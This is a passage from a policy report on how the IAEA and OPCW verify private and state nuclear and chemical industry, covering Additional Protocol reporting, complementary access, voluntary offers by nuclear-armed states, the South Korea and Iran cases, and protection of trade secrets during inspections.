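The protocol also requires states to report on places and activities that may involve no uranium or plutonium. The Irish parliament's *Containment of Nuclear Weapons Act 2003* reproduces the version that applies to Ireland and other EU countries. A state must describe every building on a nuclear site, including its use and, if that isn't obvious, its contents. It must also report where companies carry out any of 15 listed activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, reactor control rods or very pure graphite, and on what scale. It must update this information by 15 May each year.

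States must report exports of listed equipment, such as reactor pressure vessels and large coolant pumps, every quarter, giving the quantity and where the buyer intends to use it. The importing state has to confirm a shipment only if the IAEA asks. Agency staff had also suggested verifying certain imports, but the proposal was dropped in the early discussions.

The board can amend the lists of activities and equipment on the advice of an expert group. Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019) concluded in *IAEA Safeguards*, a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator, that an update was unlikely to be feasible for the time being. The lists name particular machines and parts, so a company making equipment for a new enrichment method that they don't cover would have nothing to report under them.

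### Public and private research

The reporting rules treat state and private manufacturing alike, but they distinguish between state and private research. Article 2 requires a state to report research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material, when the work is "funded, specifically authorised or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state. The fuel cycle here runs from converting uranium and making fuel to reactors, reprocessing and some waste treatment. Basic science and medical uses are exempt.

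If the research has no such link to the state, the government need only "make every reasonable effort" to report it, and only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the treatment of certain wastes that contain bomb material. The duties for a private company's work look like this:

| What the company does | What its government owes the IAEA |
|---|---|
| Makes centrifuge rotors or carries out another listed activity | A yearly report |
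| Exports listed equipment | A quarterly report |
| Does fuel-cycle research with a government grant | A yearly report |
| Does enrichment or reprocessing research with its own money | Every reasonable effort to report |
| Does research on reactor design or fuel fabrication with its own money | Nothing |

The rows on research assume that the company uses no nuclear material. If the company brings uranium into the laboratory, the ordinary safeguards agreement applies, whoever funds the research.

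Germany pressed hardest for the exception for private research. Its delegates told the IAEA's board in December 1995 that many separate bodies in industry and science planned and paid for nuclear work, most of which required no registration. Japan added that governments usually couldn't obtain such information from companies or vouch for its accuracy. The United States and most other speakers at first opposed treating private research differently. Mexico warned that "every reasonable effort" was too vague and could create loopholes. The committee's chairman kept the phrase on the understanding that it meant a very serious effort, and by January 1997 nobody objected to the separate treatment of private research. The chairman also agreed with Britain that the full duty covered research linked to the state in any way.

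The exception leaves a gap where research is privately owned. A startup could develop the lasers for a new enrichment process, and its government could truthfully report that it had asked and received no answer. But the committee was deciding how much new law to require of its members, and a government can go further with its own law. Ireland's act forbids anyone to do work relevant to the protocol's reports without authorization under government regulations, and requires those who do such work to supply information. Private research that needs a specific permit would arguably fall outside the exception.

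### Complementary access

Inspectors can visit the places in these reports, and some that no report mentions, under a procedure called complementary access. Article 4 allows a visit to check that a site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity, to resolve a question or inconsistency in a state's reports, or to confirm that a former nuclear plant is no longer usable. Which of these grounds applies, and what inspectors may do there, depends on the place.

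| Place | Ground for the visit | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on a nuclear site | Checking for undeclared material or activity | Look around, take samples, measure radiation, attach seals | No exception |
| Mines, and places with some lightly controlled nuclear material or waste | Checking for undeclared material or activity | Look around, take samples, measure radiation, count items, read records | No exception |
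| Dismantled nuclear plants | Confirming that they are out of use | The same as for a building on a nuclear site | No exception |
| Reported research laboratories and makers of listed equipment | Resolving a question | Look around, take samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
| Anywhere else | Resolving a question | Take samples first, and look around only if these leave the question open | Every reasonable effort at neighbouring places or by other means |

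The rules in Article 5, unlike those in Article 2, don't depend on who pays for the work. A government laboratory without nuclear material gets the same softer rule as a private one, unless it is on a nuclear site. The committee set firm access requirements for places with nuclear material, because they were already closely regulated, and more flexible ones for places without it.

The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' written notice of a visit, stating its reasons and what the inspectors plan to do. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another purpose, they can ask to see any other building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Rosenthal and colleagues report that in field trials, inspectors got into the extra building within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. Egypt and Syria wanted at least 48 hours' notice for every visit.

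Before asking for access to settle a question, the agency must give the state a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Visits take place in working hours, and officials of the host state may come along if they don't delay the inspectors. The protocol also bars the agency from checking the reports "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors can't work through a list of every company that makes control rods. A state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets.

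The IAEA can use information from any source when it raises a question. During the talks, South Korea proposed allowing sampling at undeclared places only to resolve questions that arose from the state's own reports and earlier visits. Agency staff objected that this would keep them from using published material, which they relied on heavily. No other country backed the proposal.

### What a sample can show

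Enriching uranium or separating plutonium releases tiny particles that settle on walls, floors and equipment, where they are very hard to remove completely. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can measure the enrichment of uranium in a single particle. They take three samples, one for the agency, one for the state and one to keep in case the first two disagree. Results take days or weeks, so sampling does not help an inspector decide on the spot whether to open the next door.

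Environmental sampling is better at finding past work with nuclear material than at explaining it. Inspectors in Iran found particles of highly enriched uranium in 2003, and the IAEA later judged that most had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. Sampling also doesn't help at a private workshop that makes centrifuge rotors but never handles uranium, because the work leaves no radioactive trace. Inspectors there have to rely on what they see and on the company's records.

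The first drafts also allowed sampling across wide areas to detect traces from plants in unknown locations. Some European governments doubted that this would work where borders were close and rivers crossed several countries. The final text allows this sampling only after the board approves the technique and its procedures, which the board has not done.

### When a company refuses

As under the CWC, a company that turns inspectors away has to deal with its own government. In Ireland, an IAEA inspector with a certificate from the authorities has the powers of an Irish official. If a company refuses entry, the inspector or an Irish official can ask a judge for a warrant. The judge needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that the place holds information or an object the inspection requires, not evidence of a crime. The inspectors can then return with the police and use reasonable force.

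Refusing a request is also an offence, punishable by a fine of up to €3,000 or six months in prison. This fine is small for a company, but carrying out listed work without authorization carries penalties of up to €500,000 and four years in prison. Directors can be personally guilty if they agreed to the offence or let it happen through neglect. Ireland has no nuclear power stations, so the act is better evidence that a state can write such powers into law than of how they work in practice.

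If the state can't arrange access to a place without declared nuclear material, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the IAEA's question in another way, for example by letting inspectors take samples at an adjacent location. Several countries wanted their constitutional protections on searches and private property to override the protocol, but the committee refused. Australia and others argued that a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for ignoring a treaty it has signed.

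If a government refuses access, the IAEA's board can demand it and report the state to the UN Security Council. In January 2020 the agency asked Iran for access to two undeclared places. Iran refused for months, the board called on it in June to cooperate, and inspectors got in that August and September. They had waited more than seven months instead of the 24 hours in the rule, but their samples still showed man-made uranium.

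### South Korea's experiments

South Korea's protocol came into force in February 2004, so its first reports were due that August. While officials were preparing them, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a state laboratory in Daejeon, disclosed that they had enriched uranium with lasers. The government told the IAEA on 23 August, and inspectors arrived within days.

That November, the agency reported to its board that in early 2000 the scientists had turned uranium metal into vapour and used lasers tuned to pick out the uranium-235. Three runs produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The average enrichment was about 10 percent, but some of it reached 77 percent, close to the level used in bombs. The metal came from a stock of about 150 kg that South Korea had made in the 1980s and also failed to declare.

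The inspectors also confirmed that in the early 1980s, scientists had irradiated a small amount of uranium in a research reactor in Seoul and separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium. IAEA environmental samples from the late 1990s had already suggested such work. Before the protocol was in force, the agency had also asked to see the laser laboratory, and the government had refused, as it was then entitled to do.

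The enriched uranium contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity, and the plutonium amounted to less than a ten-thousandth of one. No accounting system could have detected amounts this small. The government said the scientists had acted on their own, without its knowledge.

The board called South Korea's failure to report the experiments a matter of serious concern, but it found no sign that the experiments had continued and did not refer the country to the Security Council. Some safeguards experts thought this too lenient, since it suggested that a friendly country could break the rules and avoid a formal finding against it. The IAEA kept investigating, and in its statement for 2007 it concluded for the first time that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

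The protocol worked well here because the duty to report led officials to ask questions that revealed the experiments. But it depended on people answering honestly, and the experiments had finished years before. State ownership had not helped. The national office that tracked nuclear material had been part of the same institute as the laser laboratory, and South Korea later moved the tracking to a separate agency.

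### How many visits, and who stays out

The IAEA made 136 complementary access visits in 2023, roughly one for each state with a protocol. That total includes visits to buildings on nuclear sites, so it doesn't show how often inspectors enter ordinary factories. Still, there has never been a challenge inspection under the CWC. One likely reason for the difference is that IAEA staff can request access without any government making an accusation, and can present the visit as a way to answer a question.

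According to the IAEA, 144 states had additional protocols in force by 30 June 2025. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 47 states that had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no additional protocol at the end of 2024. Most of them have little or no nuclear industry.

The IAEA may still be assessing whether a state has undeclared nuclear material or activities after the state's additional protocol takes effect. In 2024, this was true of 61 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, according to JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency.

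Brazil is the most important holdout, because it enriches uranium. Its government argues that a joint agency with Argentina has inspected both countries since 1991, and that the nuclear-armed states should disarm before asking others to accept more checks. It also wants to protect the design of its centrifuges and its programme to build a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, made a protocol a condition for buying enrichment technology, but it weakened the pressure on Brazil by accepting a regional inspection system like Brazil's in the meantime. Egypt says it will not accept new duties while Israel stays outside the NPT.

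Private ownership plays little part in these refusals. A state company owns Brazil's enrichment plant and the navy owns the centrifuge design, so the secrets belong to the government.

### Iran

Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the terms voluntarily until early 2006, and again from January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal. In the second period, according to the IAEA, inspectors visited three undeclared places, at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, and found man-made uranium particles at each. After years of unsatisfactory answers from Iran, the agency concluded in 2025 that the places had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

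By then Iran had stopped applying the protocol. The United States had left the deal and reimposed sanctions, and in December 2020, days after the killing of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament ordered the government to cut back inspections unless the sanctions ended. Complementary access ended in February 2021. Iran also stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal, and the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges the country was making. Ordinary inspections of declared plants continued until Israel attacked in June 2025.

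According to the IAEA (2026), inspectors returned to the undamaged power station at Bushehr at the end of August 2025, but not to the bombed plants. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that all declared material was accounted for. Iran replied that the attacks and the continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. A new war began on 28 February and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. In the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November 2026, inspectors went only to Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

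At that meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). PressTV, which is Iranian state television, reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the accusation blamed the victim of the attacks instead of the attacker.

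The agency is most worried about an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant in 2025 but has never let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Restoring the Additional Protocol would not by itself solve this, because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement already entitles inspectors to visit plants Iran has declared.

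## How much inspection do nuclear-armed states accept at their commercial plants?

Iran must admit inspectors to every nuclear plant it declares, whether or not it does so in practice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty puts no such duty on the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China. It recognizes these five as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and it requires only its other members to accept safeguards, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor notes. A state allowed to have nuclear weapons breaks no rule by using civilian nuclear material to make them, so inspectors would have no violation to find.

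All five still let the IAEA into some civilian plants, under voluntary offer agreements. The state lists plants that the agency may inspect, and the agency chooses among them.

### Why they offered anything

West Germany and Japan sought limits on inspections because they worried about foreign competitors. That worry had already arisen during the treaty negotiations in the 1960s, because American and British companies selling the same reactors and fuel would have no inspectors. The objection mattered because West Germany and Japan had the skills to build a bomb, and the treaty would have achieved little without them.

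In 1964 the United States let the IAEA inspect one commercial plant, the Yankee power station in Massachusetts, which belonged to a group of private electric utilities. On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to open every American nuclear plant to inspection except those with direct national security significance. He said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would refuse itself. Britain made a similar offer within days.

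According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the United States still applies the agreement to show other countries that safeguards won't put their plants at an economic disadvantage. Johnson's offer took 13 years to come into force. France signed its agreement in 1978, and the Soviet Union and China followed in the 1980s. France and China signed before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

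| State | Agreement in force | What it offers | What the IAEA has selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1978, replaced in December 2020 | All civilian material, with national security exceptions | Urenco's enrichment plant at Capenhurst and two stores at Sellafield |
| United States | December 1980 | All plants without direct national security significance | One government plutonium store |
| France | September 1981 | Material that France designates | The La Hague reprocessing plant, the Melox fuel plant and the Georges Besse II enrichment plant |
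| Russia | June 1985, as the Soviet Union | Plants that the government designates | One uranium store at Angarsk |
| China | September 1989 | Plants that the government designates | The Shaanxi enrichment plant and one power reactor, the HTR-PM |

The selected plants are those on the IAEA's 2023 list. Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear disarmament (2026) gives the same numbers and types of plant for 2024.

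That makes ten plants, compared with 688 facilities under comprehensive safeguards agreements. But those ten hold about 87 tonnes of separated plutonium, 90 percent of all such plutonium under IAEA safeguards. They are poor examples of private industry, because governments or state-controlled companies own nine of them. Private companies have a large stake only in Capenhurst, through the two German utilities that own a third of Urenco.

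### From the American list to the plant gate

The best evidence about private companies comes from the United States, where they own most of the nuclear power stations. The government keeps a list of plants eligible for inspection, including NRC-licensed plants and Department of Energy sites. Officials first remove any plant with activities of direct national security significance. They alone make that judgment, and the IAEA cannot challenge it. All other licensed plants go on the list, and the NRC nominates a new one after a company applies to build it, as the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* explains. The State Department sends the list to Congress, which can disapprove it.

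The U.S. list of facilities eligible for IAEA safeguards has close to 300 entries, more than 250 of them plants that the NRC licenses. The NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018) opens with commercial power stations, such as Arkansas Nuclear One, which belongs to the utility Entergy, and Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. A plant on the list doesn't have to do anything under the agreement until the IAEA selects it.

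If the agency selects a plant, Part 75 of the federal nuclear regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, sets the company's duties. The NRC notifies the company in writing. The company then describes the plant's design, capacity and flows of material on an IAEA questionnaire, and can point out steps in its process that it considers commercially sensitive. The American government and the IAEA negotiate a facility attachment, which specifies how safeguards will work at that plant. The company may comment on drafts.

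The NRC then writes the result into the company's licence, and can order the change if the company doesn't agree to it. Because no American company can run a reactor without a licence, the government has strong leverage over the owner without owning the plant.

Before a visit, the IAEA notifies the State Department, and the NRC passes the message to the company. If the date would seriously disrupt work or key staff are away, the company can raise this with the NRC. Guards must not admit anyone whose credentials the NRC hasn't confirmed. An NRC employee stays with the inspectors throughout, and company staff may come along. The inspectors can examine records, check the plant's instruments, take their own measurements and install seals and cameras.

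IAEA inspectors can also ask the company to ship samples of nuclear material to an address they choose, subject to packaging and export rules. The United States bans sending OPCW samples abroad but has no such ban for these samples, so the government can evidently accept foreign analysis of samples from a private plant, at least where it could have kept the plant off the list of those open to inspection.

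The government can also end the arrangement at any plant, because the agreement lets it add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate" and withdraw nuclear material from safeguards. In practice the list has grown since 2009, when it held about 265 facilities, according to the NRC.

### The American plants that inspectors entered

According to the NRC, the IAEA selected and inspected 13 licensed commercial plants in the United States at various times between 1980 and 2005 (two other NRC pages list 12). Six were power reactors and five made low-enriched reactor fuel. At the other two, companies were diluting highly enriched uranium so that it could no longer be used in a bomb. The IAEA later withdrew from all of them.

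By the end of 2020, the IAEA was inspecting only one American site, a plutonium vault owned by the Department of Energy at the Savannah River nuclear complex in South Carolina, according to the NRC. Hiroshima Prefecture's figures for 2024 still show a single American storage site under inspection.

Four US commercial plants send the IAEA accounts of their nuclear material but receive no inspections. Framatome's plant in Washington state, Westinghouse's in South Carolina and Global Nuclear Fuel's in North Carolina make reactor fuel, and Urenco's in New Mexico enriches uranium. They report under a separate protocol that lets the agency select a plant for accounting without inspection.

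The reporting takes little work. PolicyRisk's *US-IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Paper Trail Extended* cites an NRC estimate of 3,234 hours a year for everyone who reports under Part 75, or about 320 hours for each of ten organizations. About six of them are in Puerto Rico and other American territories in the Caribbean, which have a separate safeguards agreement under the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America.

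Westinghouse accepts full safeguards at its plant in Västerås, Sweden, and Urenco accepts them at its German and Dutch plants, all in countries without nuclear weapons. Neither company has IAEA inspectors at its similar plants in the United States. The difference comes from each country's nuclear-weapon status and the IAEA's choice of where to spend its money, not from private ownership, since the same companies run the plants in both cases.

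### Britain after Euratom

Until the end of 2020, Britain offered inspections under a three-way agreement with the IAEA and Euratom. To prepare for leaving Euratom, the government signed a replacement with the IAEA in June 2018, and it took effect on 31 December 2020. Like the old agreement, the new one covers all civilian nuclear material, and the government can make exceptions only for national security.

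The IAEA kept visiting the British plants it had selected. Hiroshima Prefecture cites the British regulator's count of 37 IAEA inspections in its report for 2024. The larger change was at the civilian plants the IAEA has not selected. Euratom inspectors used to have a right to enter those too, but only British inspectors now carry out the regular safeguards inspections there.

France still has both systems. Euratom's inspectors can visit every French plant that holds civilian nuclear material, and the French government can't exclude a civilian plant by taking it off a list. France shows that a nuclear-armed state can accept compulsory international inspection across its whole civilian nuclear industry. But it has accepted this only from a body that it runs with its European partners, and the inspections don't cover its military material.

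The IAEA inspects commercial plants in nuclear-armed states much less than those in states without nuclear weapons. In 2024 France had 17 facilities open to IAEA inspection, and the agency visited three of them. It made ten visits totaling 61 person-days, according to Hiroshima Prefecture. The standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons allows about 50 days a year at a single reactor. France's La Hague is one of the world's largest reprocessing plants, and 61 person-days across three sites can't be enough to follow its plutonium from start to finish.

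### India's listed reactors

India has nuclear weapons but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the treaty does not recognize it as a nuclear-weapon state. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, exporting countries largely stopped selling it reactors and fuel. A deal with the United States in the 2000s reopened that trade. In return, India separated its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and placed the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, through an agreement that took effect in May 2009.

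India itself decided which plants to list as civilian. The list has since grown to 22 reactors by Findlay's count, including some still under construction. The IAEA counts the same reactors as 11 power stations, because it treats each pair as one facility. Three fuel plants and two stores are also under safeguards. Other reactors are not, and India can use them for its weapons programme.

India's safeguards agreement is stricter than the voluntary offers of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. India can't withdraw a listed reactor on its own, because safeguards end only when India and the IAEA agree that the reactor is no longer usable. The preamble reserves India's right to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop, but nobody has tested what that would allow. India accepted the stricter terms because it needed foreign uranium, which the five recognized states could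 already buy.

The agreement is weak evidence about private companies, because a state company runs the listed power stations. Findlay doubts that it does much to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. It places a considerable burden on the IAEA in a country that already has nuclear weapons.

### Additional Protocols with exceptions

All five recognized states have also accepted some of the measures in the Additional Protocol. The Chinese and Russian versions provide information but do not allow complementary access, and India's does not allow it either. Britain and France allow limited access. The United States adopted nearly the whole standard text, including complementary access, and was the first of the five to receive a complementary access visit, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024).

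The American version of the Additional Protocol has a large exception that lets the government exclude any case where the protocol would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to places and information connected with them. A state without nuclear weapons can use managed access to protect secrets, but it can't exclude a site altogether on these grounds. Using the American exception doesn't violate the agreement, because the agreement itself allows it, whereas the president's power to refuse a chemical inspection comes only from American law and may conflict with the CWC.

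The United States signed the Additional Protocol in 1998, but it took effect only in 2009, after Congress passed a law to implement it. The law's steps for consent and administrative warrants are much the same as those in the chemical weapons act. NRC's *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists the protocol's new requirements for licensed companies, which must report on fuel-cycle research, the manufacture of nuclear equipment, and exports and imports of certain items. Inspectors may take environmental samples only where the government specifically authorizes it.

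The IAEA may enter any building on a site at short notice only where it has selected a facility, which excludes nearly all American power stations. Reporting requirements apply more widely, and companies must file every January 31, even if only to say that nothing has changed. The NRC has sent the IAEA several hundred entries about the organizations it licenses.

### What the offers are worth

The American inspections between 1980 and 2005 show that private plants in a nuclear-armed state can host international inspectors. The government could open reactors it didn't own, and the companies kept running their plants while inspectors checked the records and the fuel. An AI treaty between the United States and China would need more than this, because each country would want assurance that the other had kept its promises, and the nuclear-armed states' offers to accept inspection were never meant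 to provide that.

These safeguards agreements put no limit on weapons work. A government can keep its military plants off the list of sites open to inspection, and the IAEA checks only that nuclear material under safeguards hasn't been removed without notice. For 2024 the agency found no sign that any had. The American government could run a secret weapons laboratory next to a listed power station and still comply with its agreement.

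Inspections also cover few plants, and the share may fall. Findlay reports that the IAEA's budget includes no money for verification under the voluntary offers, so the agency has to fund it from other sources. China had 30 reactors under construction in August 2024, and Findlay expects none of them to come under IAEA safeguards. The agency has selected only one Chinese reactor, a 200-megawatt prototype.

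The original argument for the offers was fairness, and by that measure the result is disappointing. In 2023 Japan had 126 facilities under safeguards and Germany had 65, while the United States had one, which isn't commercial. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept the same comprehensive safeguards as everyone else. Some countries without nuclear weapons, including Japan, have asked for wider use of the existing offers. The offers still commit the five governments to the principle that their civilian industry can be inspected, and a company in Japan can point out that its American competitors are on the list.

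Some of the nominally voluntary inspections are in practice obligatory. Countries that sell nuclear material or equipment to Britain and France have attached conditions to certain sales, and Findlay notes that some plants there must be under safeguards as a result.

The case for training and testing is stronger. A new inspector can learn at a large working plant in a country where a mistake wouldn't start a diplomatic crisis, and the agency can test equipment there before relying on it elsewhere. The Chinese reactor burns fuel pebbles, as X-energy's planned reactor would, and inspectors who work out how to account for them in China could use the method in any country that buys such a reactor. American companies can practise too. In 2014 and 2015 the NRC held workshops at selected plants that included mock IAEA visits to check their designs, so that staff who had never met an IAEA inspector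 would know what to expect.

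## How do inspectors check a plant without learning its trade secrets?

A company that lets inspectors into its plant risks revealing how the plant works. Inspectors have to see enough to rule out cheating, and much of what they look at, such as which machines the company uses and what goes into them, would also interest a competitor. At some plants, secrecy also serves the treaty's goal of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, because an inspector who learned how to build a uranium centrifuge could help another country make a bomb.

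### What a visitor could learn

The American trial inspection at Monsanto's herbicide plant in 1990 included a test of whether an inspector could learn trade secrets. A Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant joined the inspectors with instructions to spy. By looking around and reading records, the engineer learned enough about the process to save a competitor significant time and money, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The test probably exaggerated the danger, because the engineer had two and a half days to spy, no inspection duties and less supervision than the rest of the team.

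Ordinary details of a plant can reveal its processes. Container labels show ingredients and suppliers, and dials show temperatures and pressures. Residue in a valve may contain traces of other products made with the same equipment. Chemical companies often keep such details secret instead of patenting them, because a patent publishes the invention and some countries barely enforce patents. Small companies that depend on one special process have the most to lose.

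But spies have easier methods than infiltrating an inspection team, such as bribing an employee. Eight of the 11 American chemical companies that answered a 1992 survey reported attempts to take their information. They counted 21 incidents, and current or former employees took part in 37 percent of them. The sample is tiny, and companies that had suffered thefts were probably more likely to reply.

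### The rules for company data

The chemical industry asked for special protection, and the negotiators added the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* to the CWC. The annex allows inspectors to request only the information they need and forbids them to record unrelated things they happen to see. OPCW staff may see confidential data only if their work requires it, and where possible the data does not identify the plant. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, but the annex's ban on disclosing what they learned on duty has no end date.

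A state can designate any information it supplies as confidential, and mark it as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. The OPCW's criteria (2008) include the damage that disclosure could do and the advantage it could give someone else. In Britain the inspected company has to agree to the grade of its inspection report. Governments also use the grades for their own secrets. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons asked for its name to be highly protected. It is widely understood to be South Korea, but the OPCW still calls it "a State Party" in its annual report.

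OPCW members are entitled to each other's declarations, so a company's figures can reach 192 other governments. Those governments must protect the figures at the same level of confidentiality, but the OPCW has no control over their staff, who could leak them. The best protection is to report less, and the American chemical industry asked to declare production in broad ranges, as OCPFs now do.

The state and the OPCW can negotiate a facility agreement for plants that inspectors are likely to revisit, mainly those handling Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals. The agreement specifies which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, how they may take samples and which documents stay at the plant. During the 1990 trial inspection at the Alcolac plant in Baltimore, the company installed a locked container for drawings that inspectors would need on later visits, so no confidential drawings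 left the site.

If an inspector leaks information, the Director-General can discipline the inspector and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the threat of prosecution would have much effect, because the inspector would also have to be in a country willing to prosecute. The OPCW accepts no liability for leaks. An American company can claim damages from the US government, but it must first make a plausible case that the inspection was the source of the leak.

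### Managed access

Much of the protection during a visit is simple, such as a sheet over a machine or tape over a dial. Under the managed access rules for challenge inspections, the site can also remove papers, log off computers, limit sample testing to listed chemicals and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area. If the state restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

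British companies can use similar methods in routine inspections. The UK government advises them to use them sparingly, because a plant that covers up too much will look suspicious and get more questions.

One method is random selective access. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may enter any five they choose. If one building contains weapons work, they have a 25 percent chance of picking it. If the work occupies four buildings, they have a 72 percent chance of picking at least one. The inspectors never see the other 15 buildings, but the site's operator can't know in advance which ones they will skip.

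Article 7 of the Additional Protocol gives states a similar right to managed access when IAEA inspectors use complementary access. A state can ask for it to protect commercial secrets, to stop the spread of knowledge useful for weapons, or to meet safety and security rules, and can tell the agency in advance where it may do so. But the arrangements must not prevent inspectors from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The preamble to Britain's protocol (UK government, 2024) also restates the agency's duty to "take every precaution" to protect industrial secrets. The state and the agency negotiate how much an inspector has to see for an assurance to be credible, sometimes on the day of the visit.

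### Blinded instruments

To identify the chemicals in a sample, inspectors use an instrument that separates them, breaks up their molecules and records the pattern of fragments, which is different for each chemical. Normally the instrument shows every compound in the sample, including a company's secret ingredients. A blinded version compares the patterns with a stored library and displays only the names of treaty chemicals that match.

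The Office of Technology Assessment described two drawbacks. A match is only probable, so an analyst usually needs to look at the pattern before trusting it. The instrument also can't recognize a poison that isn't in its library. The treaty's members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only after an attack with one in England in 2018, so a library limited to the earlier lists could have missed them, though an analyst looking at the full pattern might have noticed something odd.

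Companies also had to consider that an instrument might display very little but store everything on a hidden chip, which is a good reason for the inspected state to check the equipment before it enters the plant. In practice, though, covers and escorts matter more than blinded instruments because inspectors rarely take samples.

### Why uranium enrichment is the hardest case

A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves outward, leaving a slightly higher share of uranium-235 near the centre. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many in a cascade. The same machines can make reactor fuel with about 4 percent uranium-235 or bomb material with 90 percent, depending on how the operator connects the pipes and how often the gas passes through.

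A commercial enrichment plant could make bomb material with a very small part of its capacity, which is measured in tonnes of separative work. Making one significant quantity of 90 percent material from natural uranium takes about 5.4 tonnes, if the leftover uranium contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Urenco's main plant at Capenhurst had a capacity of 850 tonnes a year by 1994, according to *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Baker, Dekker and colleagues, 1994). A fiftieth of that plant could have made enough for a bomb in about four months, or in about one month if it started with the plant's own 4 percent fuel. These estimates ignore the efficiency lost by rearranging the cascades.

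Inspectors want to see the pipes in the cascade hall, but the hall also contains the centrifuges. Their design is commercially valuable, and governments treat it as a state secret because it could help another country build a hidden plant. State ownership would not remove this concern, since Brazil's government protects its centrifuges just as carefully. Centrifuge designs have leaked before. A. Q. Khan took them from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, though he worked for a Dutch contractor, not an inspectorate.

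In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, a former IAEA official recalls that in the early days agency inspectors were refused entry to Urenco's plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. From outside, they could not rule out that the plant was making highly enriched uranium.

### The compromise of 1983

*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) describes more than a decade of disagreement over inspecting centrifuge plants, especially over access to sensitive areas. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) began working on a common approach with the IAEA and Euratom. Urenco's three governments (Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany) found it hard to agree even among themselves. By late 1981, Britain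 and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal with the inspectors over the plant at Almelo.

Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* reports that after two and a half years the project recommended "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors would do most of their work outside the cascade halls but could enter them without warning a limited number of times a year. All six governments agreed to apply this to their commercial centrifuge plants, which answered the worry that one company would have to admit inspectors while its competitors did not. The rule has no effect in a nuclear-armed state until the IAEA selects a plant there.

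### Inside the cascade hall

According to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), inspectors typically make 4 to 14 of these visits a year and ask to enter the cascade hall within two hours of notifying the national authorities. Staff have time to cover some equipment, but probably not to undo a rearranged cascade and remove the evidence.

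| What inspectors do | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Compare the hall with reference photographs | Added equipment for feeding in or taking out gas, or cascades newly connected in series |
| Measure radiation from the pipes | Whether the gas inside is highly enriched |
| Wipe surfaces with cloths | Particles of highly enriched uranium, including from earlier production |

Inspectors can do all of these checks without knowing the details of the rotors or bearings inside the centrifuge casings. The photographs show sensitive equipment, so they stay at the plant in a container that both the state and the IAEA have sealed. Designers can help by labelling the pipes and leaving them in view, so that an inspector can follow them from end to end. IAEA criteria also provide for gas sampling in the hall, but operators seldom allow it.

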